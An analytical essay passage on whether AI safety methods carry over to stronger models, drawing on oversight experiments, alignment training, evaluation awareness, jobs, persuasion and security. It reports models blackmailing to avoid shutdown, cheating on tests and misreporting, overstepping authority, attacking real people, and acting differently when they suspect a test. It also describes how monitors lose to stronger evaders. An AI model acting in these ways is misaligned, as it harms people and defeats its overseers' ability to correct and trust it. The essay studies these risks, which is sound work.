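On a set of language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues changed the training to reward confident predictions, which would raise the student's score in the example above from 75 to 84. The researchers think a student can learn this much from a weaker teacher because it can already do much of what the task requires, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use.

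This supports the recurrence claim, since weak supervision partly worked across a very large capability gap. But no method worked consistently across tasks. The student models did particularly badly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

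The experiment is easier than the real problem in two ways. First, the large models were trained on a vast amount of human writing, which contained human-level answers to the kinds of questions in the test. Superhuman knowledge may not be written down anywhere, so it could be harder to draw out. Second, GPT-4 had little reason to learn the errors of a small model, but a superhuman model will have learned human habits well, including human errors. A future student might therefore learn to give answers that its teachers will wrongly approve. The method could then fail once the student becomes good at predicting its teacher, which is the kind of threshold that the novelty claim predicts.

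In later theory, the main limits come from the teacher and the training objective. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the weak teacher must generalise well and be well calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Developers must also avoid training the student for too long, or it will learn the teacher's mistakes. This is discouraging if the teachers are people, because the students will improve much faster than people will.

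OpenAI planned to have people supervise an AI system near their own level and have AI take over from there. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then co-led the company's work on aligning superintelligence, described a plan to train an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a person, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort.

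### Guards against stronger opponents

Plans of this kind depend on scalable oversight, the methods by which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well such oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which a supervisor, the "Guard", tries to catch or stop the model it oversees, the "Houdini".

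They gave each model a separate rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. A Guard with rating G beats a Houdini with rating H with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. A 400-point gap means that people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about ten times in eleven.

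| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them | Discusses the evidence and votes to expel a suspect | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues one side of a question against another debater | Judges which side is correct | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a working program | Inspects the program | 10.0% |
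| Wargames | Plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Plays the monitor that tries to contain it | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is no better than the others, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the remaining games, the Guard succeeded about one time in ten. These are the best rates Engels and colleagues could calculate after allowing for intermediate supervisors between the Guard and the Houdini. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

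In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, Guards (the supervisors) gained more from extra general ability than Houdinis (the models trying to evade them). Houdinis gained more in Backdoor Code, but mainly because stronger models were better at writing faults that worked. They were no better at hiding working faults from the Guard. Developers might therefore improve oversight by choosing procedures in which extra ability helps the supervisor most.

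The success rates decline smoothly, as the recurrence claim would suggest, but this is weak evidence against a threshold. Engels and colleagues calculated the rates from straight lines fitted to the available ratings, so a sudden change beyond the range of the tested models would not appear. They also instructed the Houdinis to misbehave in fairly simple games, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out.

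### A chain is as reliable as the product of its links

If one supervisor can't manage a large gap, several might divide it between them. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every check must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain holds is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance that one check succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did. Ten checks that each succeed 95 percent of the time give a chain that holds only 60 percent of the time. For the whole chain to be 99 percent reliable, each of the ten checks would have to be about 99.9 percent reliable.

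Adding supervisors makes each check more likely to succeed, because it covers a smaller gap, but more checks have to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first supervisor, skill in each role rises point for point with general ability, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage when the two players are equally able. The formula used by Engels and colleagues then gives these results.

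| Number of checks | Gap covered by each | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Four checks work much better than one, but the chain still fails two times in three, and eight checks work less well than four. The outcome depends heavily on the Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini. If that advantage were 800 points instead of 400, four checks would succeed 88 percent of the time. If the Houdini had the advantage instead, a single check would be best, because each extra check would add a game that the Guard would probably lose.

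Real checks may also affect one another. A misaligned model that passes one check could approve an equally misaligned successor, which would make the next check almost worthless. But people might notice a problem halfway along and start again from the last model they trust. Engels and colleagues tested only single checks, and acknowledge that links between steps could worsen or reduce errors.

Companies would also have to repeat the process as they built new systems, and a safeguard that carries over from each system to the next can still be too unreliable for a long series of them. If each complete chain had a 1 percent chance of failing irreversibly, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after 69 repetitions, or in less than six years at one chain a month.

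### Teaching the reasons

Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behaviour for its Claude 4 models consisted of conversations. This had worked for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But when testers put Claude 4 in fictional situations where it could act on its own, it sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of this behavior to gaps in the safety training. It suggests that the model, without relevant training, treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. The old safeguard failed at a kind of threshold, but the threshold was a change in how people used the model.

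Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in dilemmas like those used to test it. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also discussed its values and explained its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of these examples.

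They got the same result with less than a twenty-eighth of the text by using examples much less like the test. In these examples, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma. The user asks for advice, and the AI gives a thoughtful answer based on Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. A model trained this way also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the three tests.

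The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit the constitution more closely, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19 percent. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. Similar gains lasted through later training by trial and error.

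Training a model on dilemmas like those in a test can make its score a misleading guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with newer methods and not on those dilemmas.

These results support the recurrence claim by showing that some alignment training carries over to situations it never covered. But most of the experiments tested a model in new situations without making it much more capable. Anthropic has applied the methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards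 cheating.

Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less hopeful. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that good generalisation is possible, while Lindsey described what often happens in practice.

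*Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model misbehaved when METR reworded the prompts from a well-known test but not when METR used the original wording. METR concluded that the model's training had fitted those particular prompts too closely. There is little reason to trust a safeguard in a much more capable system if it fails when prompts are reworded.

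*Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training AI in advance on decisions from the later stages, such as whether to evade human control, or how to run the world if the chance arises. This would bring the dangerous situations closer to the training data, but according to the essay, it could backfire if the training amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

### Tests made from real failures

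OpenAI found something similar with the long-running model whose internal use it paused. When the model improved on tests built from those incidents, it also behaved more safely in real work. The incidents happened partly because the model failed to retain its instructions during long tasks, and training it to retain them kept it aligned for longer.

OpenAI also replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be minor. It then reported several weeks without a serious problem. This is good evidence that real incidents make better tests than imagined ones, but because OpenAI repaired and tested the same model, it doesn't show whether the safeguards would work at the next stage.

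In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some of them it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

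Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the pause. OpenAI had made the model less "lazy", so it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. But a model that keeps trying is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. Training that makes a model more useful can therefore weaken a safeguard that worked on its predecessor.

The Astra decision shows that tests can still work on a stronger model when a remedy does not. OpenAI's alignment training did not keep the stronger model up to the company's standard, but its tests detected the failure. Supporters of the recurrence claim can point out that overstepping instructions was a familiar problem and that familiar tests found it. Supporters of the novelty claim can reply that testing will work only until a model's failures stop showing up in tests.

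More capable models don't always behave worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). All five cheated, but the more capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concluded that training mattered more than raw ability. The five models had fairly similar abilities, though, so these results can't rule out a change at a much higher level of ability.

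Protection against misuse has improved between generations of models. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. For a later generation, they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long. They still bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested.

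Even a safeguard that improves may not improve enough. Suppose a new model makes a dangerous mistake in 0.5 percent of its tasks, compared with 1 percent for the old one. If people trusted the old model with 1,000 unsupervised tasks and trust the new one with 10,000, dangerous mistakes rise from 10 to 50. This is why Anthropic could describe its Claude Mythos model as both its best-aligned model so far and the one whose alignment failures were the most dangerous, as thezvi reports in *Claude Mythos*.

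### When a model suspects a test

Newer models do better on some safety tests, but they also suspect more often that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

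A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested for this effect with a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut. Some attempts included an added sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark for measuring the behaviour of AI agents. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts without the sentence and 7 percent with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 percent.

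This could lead a developer to greatly overestimate how much a newer model has improved. Suppose these rates held for all tasks, and both models recognised nine tests in ten. In the developer's tests, cheating would fall from about 53 percent in Fable 5.1 to about 10 percent in Fable 5.2. In real use, it would fall only from 57 to 34 percent.

The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they fit a wider pattern. Across a whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated about 30 percent of the time. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed to elicit cheating.

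In 43 percent of its test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figure was 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic did not report whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for this influence.

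During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real.

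Bad test results are therefore stronger evidence than good ones. A model that misbehaves in a test is capable of misbehaving, whether or not it detected the test. A model that scores well may have done so only because it detected the test, and this becomes more likely with each generation that is better at detecting tests.

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise as tests. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic now bases some tests on transcripts of real work inside the company, but it doesn't consider realism enough and wants other kinds of evidence too. Developers can also compare tests with real use, and OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists a study that does this for AI agents. Such comparisons avoid the recognition problem, but only for failures that happen in ordinary use and that somebody notices.

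### What would change either side's mind

In all these experiments, the researchers could find out the right answer, which people supervising a superintelligence may be unable to do. Burns and colleagues had correct labels to compare with the student's answers. Engels and colleagues knew which player was the Mafia, and anyone who reads a transcript can recognise blackmail. A supervisor of a system far beyond human ability might approve a harmful plan and never learn that it was a mistake. The experiments also provide little evidence about how a model would behave if it could take control, since none of the models could.

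In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. These views are compatible if stronger systems will pose new problems. But it would be inconsistent to treat every failure in today's models as a warning and every success as irrelevant. If a failure to generalise from one test to another counts as evidence that stronger systems will pose new problems, the success of training on ethical advice has to count as evidence against it.

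Mathematics lets researchers test human supervision of work beyond human ability, because a proof checker can verify the results. AI can now produce proofs that few people could find. Researchers could train a model using only the judgements of people who don't fully understand its proofs, then use the checker to see how many are correct, and repeat this with stronger models and harder problems. If the share of correct proofs stayed high or fell slowly, people who hold the novelty claim would have a reason to expect more from human supervision. If the model began to produce convincing but false proofs once the problems exceeded the judges' ability, the recurrence claim would lose support. Even a good result would not show whether the same training could teach good values, which no program can check.

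A second test would keep one safeguard unchanged through several generations of models. Researchers would publish a forecast of its failure rate before each new model, then measure the actual rate in situations the model didn't recognise as tests. Failure rates of 8, 6 and then 5 percent, as forecast, would be real evidence that lessons carry over, particularly if one of the models had gained an ability, such as long autonomous work, that people had expected to cause trouble. If the rate instead jumped from 5 to 40 percent at about the same level of ability in several companies' models, and more of the same training didn't bring it down, the novelty claim would be much stronger.

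This works only if the threshold is named in advance. Otherwise, if an old method succeeds, supporters of the novelty claim can always move the threshold higher, and if it fails, supporters of the recurrence claim can always say it needed a little more work.

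## Whether society adapts before the next stage

A failure inside an AI model does less damage if employers, voters and the people who run computer systems have already adjusted to AI. Supporters of the recurrence claim and people who regard AI as a normal technology both expect familiar problems. The first group thinks harm grows as models improve, while the second thinks it grows as people put the models to use, which gives institutions time to respond.

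By late 2026, researchers had measured some of these effects in work, persuasion and computer security. Neither side has published predictions specific enough to check against the results, so the table lists what each view implies.

| Problem | If present problems return in harder form | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Better models replace beginners first, then experienced workers | Job losses follow adoption, and people move into other tasks, including checking AI |
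| Persuasion | Better models change more minds | Opinion changes little, because few people listen to strangers for long |
| Security | Each generation of models makes attacks faster and more frequent | Defenders use the same models, and the result depends on how fast they install repairs |

### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence on work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly American payroll records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups, using ratings of how much of each job's work a language model could take over.

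Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). In the data for July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent.

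Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss them at a higher rate. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the exposed jobs.

Two further comparisons connect the gap to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, and found that youth employment fell in jobs where people mostly hand over whole tasks to the model but was flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it as an assistant. The fall was also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. They describe these results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

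One reason for their caution is that exposed jobs employ far more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. It's unclear which figure is better. The smaller one is right if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but if AI hurts graduates precisely because it can do what they learned at university, the larger one is right.

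The gap is smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration. The 19 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country, but both sources show a real change for beginners in office work.

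Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, reject the claim that AI is already taking these jobs. One rival explanation for the decline is the rise in interest rates a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by allowing for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and their estimate barely changed. The pandemic is harder for them to rule out, because exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and then declined relative to others, so part of the later fall began before ChatGPT. They calculate that 13 of the 30 points lost since the peak reversed the boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below where they stood before it.

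Findings from other countries are mixed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) adds that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, where AI is an unlikely cause.

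The French Treasury (DG Trésor) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms still use it only modestly.

### How far businesses have adopted AI

Adoption figures depend heavily on the question asked. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, found that 67 percent of firms used generative AI at the start of 2026. Their survey left out firms with fewer than 20 employees and counted firms that were only experimenting, so the higher figure doesn't show that France is far ahead.

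In the French survey, Genre and Parpais questioned some 7,000 firms. Only 31 percent of those that used generative AI had seen productivity gains, and 38 percent of all firms named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to doing more with it. This fits the normal-technology view, in which a new tool arrives years before anyone reorganises work around it. But the firms also expect larger productivity gains over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment.

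The widening gap for young Americans fits both views. Between 2022 and 2026 models improved and more people used them, so we can't tell from the trend over time which caused it. The comparison between states is slightly more informative, because the same models were on sale everywhere and jobs fell most in the states where people used the models most. That favours adoption as the cause, although states with heavy use also differ from the others in many other ways.

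The job market also shows some sign of adjusting. The two most exposed groups provided 57 percent of young people's jobs in 2022, so an 11 percent fall in those jobs cut youth employment by about 6 percent. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of this, and youth employment in the sample fell only 2 percent overall. But employment of people aged 35 to 40 grew by 11 percent over the same period, so young workers still fell behind them.

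Job loss has the same cause at each stage, as the retraining example showed, and so far experience has protected people from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach than knowledge they acquire through practice. If so, the sensible response is to gain practical experience quickly, but that requires a first job. A profession that takes on a fifth fewer beginners each year will have about a fifth fewer people with ten years' experience a decade later, unless people enter by another route. Employers who adapt well to present models by hiring fewer beginners could therefore lack the experts they need to check the next ones. If later models also acquire practical knowledge, experience will no longer protect people from job loss.

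### Winning an argument and finding a listener

Test results and effects on society differ most for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a topic unrelated to politics.

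The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to research them.

| Persuader | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, at about 55 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 almost at once. Its advantage seems to come from volume. Across all groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true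 ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

More capable models are also more persuasive, as the recurrence claim implies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a test of 19 models in which each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to their persuasive effect. The developer's choices also affect persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

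All these experiments put people into a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups and gave them a chatbot for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and the third group then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

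Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the one open conversation. The difference is smaller on a finer scale of attitudes, where the open conversation had about ten times the effect. Most of the difference probably reflects how much argument users were exposed to. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to make its case, and a user who asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets may hardly ever mention economic policy.

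### Why a strong persuader can have little effect

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps. People have to receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory studies mostly measure the second step, because the researchers have already paid for the first. The average effect on a population is roughly

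share of people reached × change in those people × share of the change that lasts.

Each factor can be small. The Democratic consulting firm Vector Political told CBS News for *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that it had sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 midterm campaign, leading to over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI, or about 1.2 per hundred texts. If 1.2 percent of voters had such a conversation and each moved by 13 points, as in the experiments, average opinion would move by about 0.16 points. On the trend that Vargiu and Nai describe, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add about five points of persuasive power, raising the average shift to 0.22 points. Tripling the number of voters who reply, with each still moving by 13 points, would raise it from 0.16 to 0.47.

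Most of the change also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable. At that rate of decay, the voters in the example would have moved by about 0.02 points on average.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the midterms confirm the gap between tests and reality. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 percent of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence campaigns did no better. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles.

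The election is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and an altered video of an opponent differs from a conversation that answers a voter's objections. But in the midterms, a persuasive technology was cheap and widely available for a whole campaign without visibly affecting the result.

So far, the normal-technology view has the better record on elections. The cause of the problem is also old, since a campaign or a government directs the system, and people's limited attention still protects them. That protection could weaken as people rely more on chatbots for news and advice, because whoever controls the chatbot would already have an audience. Velez and colleagues tested this on a small scale and found that one chatbot arguing about one policy for two months had little effect. A company's assistant that argued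 about everything for years could have a larger effect, and one percentage point can decide a close election.

Limited attention protects the public but not the people who supervise AI, because it's their job to read what the system writes. A misaligned system that wanted more freedom would need to convince only a few of them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this danger, which has no close counterpart in campaigning. Their experiment suggests limiting how much an AI may write to its auditors, and how fast, as a precaution. These limits would stop working if stronger models learned to persuade with a few well-chosen sentences.

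*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were largely unable to tell which of a persuader's claims were false, so many could not really inspect the reasons they were given.

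### When attackers and defenders have the same tools

In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

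The ability to find flaws favours careful defenders, because whoever finds a flaw first can repair it before anyone else knows about it. The ability to exploit a flaw, by turning it into a working attack, also helps attackers who start only after a repair has drawn attention to it. Defenders can use this second ability to decide which flaws are urgent.

Anthropic's restriction gave defenders a head start that depended on one company controlling the model. Defenders had no such head start in October. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that word leaked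 early and that many people feared attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers. Nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

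Whether AI changed the balance or only the speed depends on two times. Let a be the number of days from when a flaw becomes known until attackers can use it, and r the number of days until a particular website installs the repair. The site is exposed for

r − a

days if r is larger, and is safe otherwise. Suppose attackers once needed 30 days and the site needed 20. If AI makes both of them ten times as fast, attackers need 3 days and the site needs 2, so everyone hurries but the site is still safe. If attackers need 3 days and the site can only get down to 12, it is exposed for nine days, even though both sides have the same models.

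The second outcome is a real possibility because different things slow attackers and defenders. An attacker's work is mostly technical, and AI speeds it up directly. A defender such as a hospital or local council also has to test the fix, find a quiet hour to install it and sometimes wait for a supplier. Kapoor and colleagues would call this an institutional bottleneck, and people could reduce the delay it causes.

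In the PHP case the speed clearly changed, but there is no good evidence that the balance between attackers and defenders did. AI helped defenders find the flaws, and the usual remedies of repairing the software and blocking access to the flaws in the meantime seem to have worked for at least the first days. But the software was famous and the case drew worldwide press coverage. The same remedies might have failed for a similar flaw in an obscure program that nobody maintains. Five days without a report of mass attacks also doesn't rule out attacks that went unnoticed.

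Security problems, like other kinds of misuse, fit well with the claim that similar problems recur at each stage. Experience with security fixes will remain useful as long as defenders can install them fast enough. That experience would help less if an AI system were attacking on its own initiative, because restricting who may use the model would not stop the model from acting.

### What to measure next

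A society can appear to have adapted to AI shortly before it falls behind. Suppose a government faces 5 new AI problems this year and the number doubles annually, while it can solve 12 this year and increases that capacity by 20 percent annually. It solves every problem in the first two years, and would appear from the data to be comfortably in control. In the third year it faces 20 problems, solves about 17 and leaves 3 unsolved. By the end of the fourth, 22 are unsolved.

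All measurements so far come from a period when experienced people could still do most jobs better than AI and people chose when to take its advice. Data from that period cannot show what happens when either condition ends. Studies of one problem at a time also miss accumulative risk, in which several problems, each tolerable alone, together weaken the same institutions.

Longer data series would at least show the direction of change, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues already publish employment indicators every month. The most important sign would be the gap spreading to workers in their thirties, because that would mean experience had stopped protecting them. Researchers should also follow the people who failed to get a first job in 2023 or 2024, since a late start is much less serious than none at all. The payroll sample cannot show which of these happened, because some of those people may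 have joined new firms outside it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal source would frequently record the age and occupation of everyone employed.

Researchers could repeat the eight-week persuasion experiment on each new generation of models, with the same policy and design, and record how often the subject came up. If the effect rose while the number of political conversations stayed level, better models would be the cause. If both rose together, the cause would more likely be people's growing reliance on chatbots. In that case, rules about what an assistant may argue for would be a more direct remedy than limits on capability.

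The simplest record is the one for security, which lists the attack time a and the repair time r for every serious flaw. Defenders are keeping pace if repair times fall at least as fast as attack times over several generations of models. An average repair time would be misleading because attackers can pick the targets that are slowest to get the repair, so the record should include the time it takes to repair 95 percent of affected machines.
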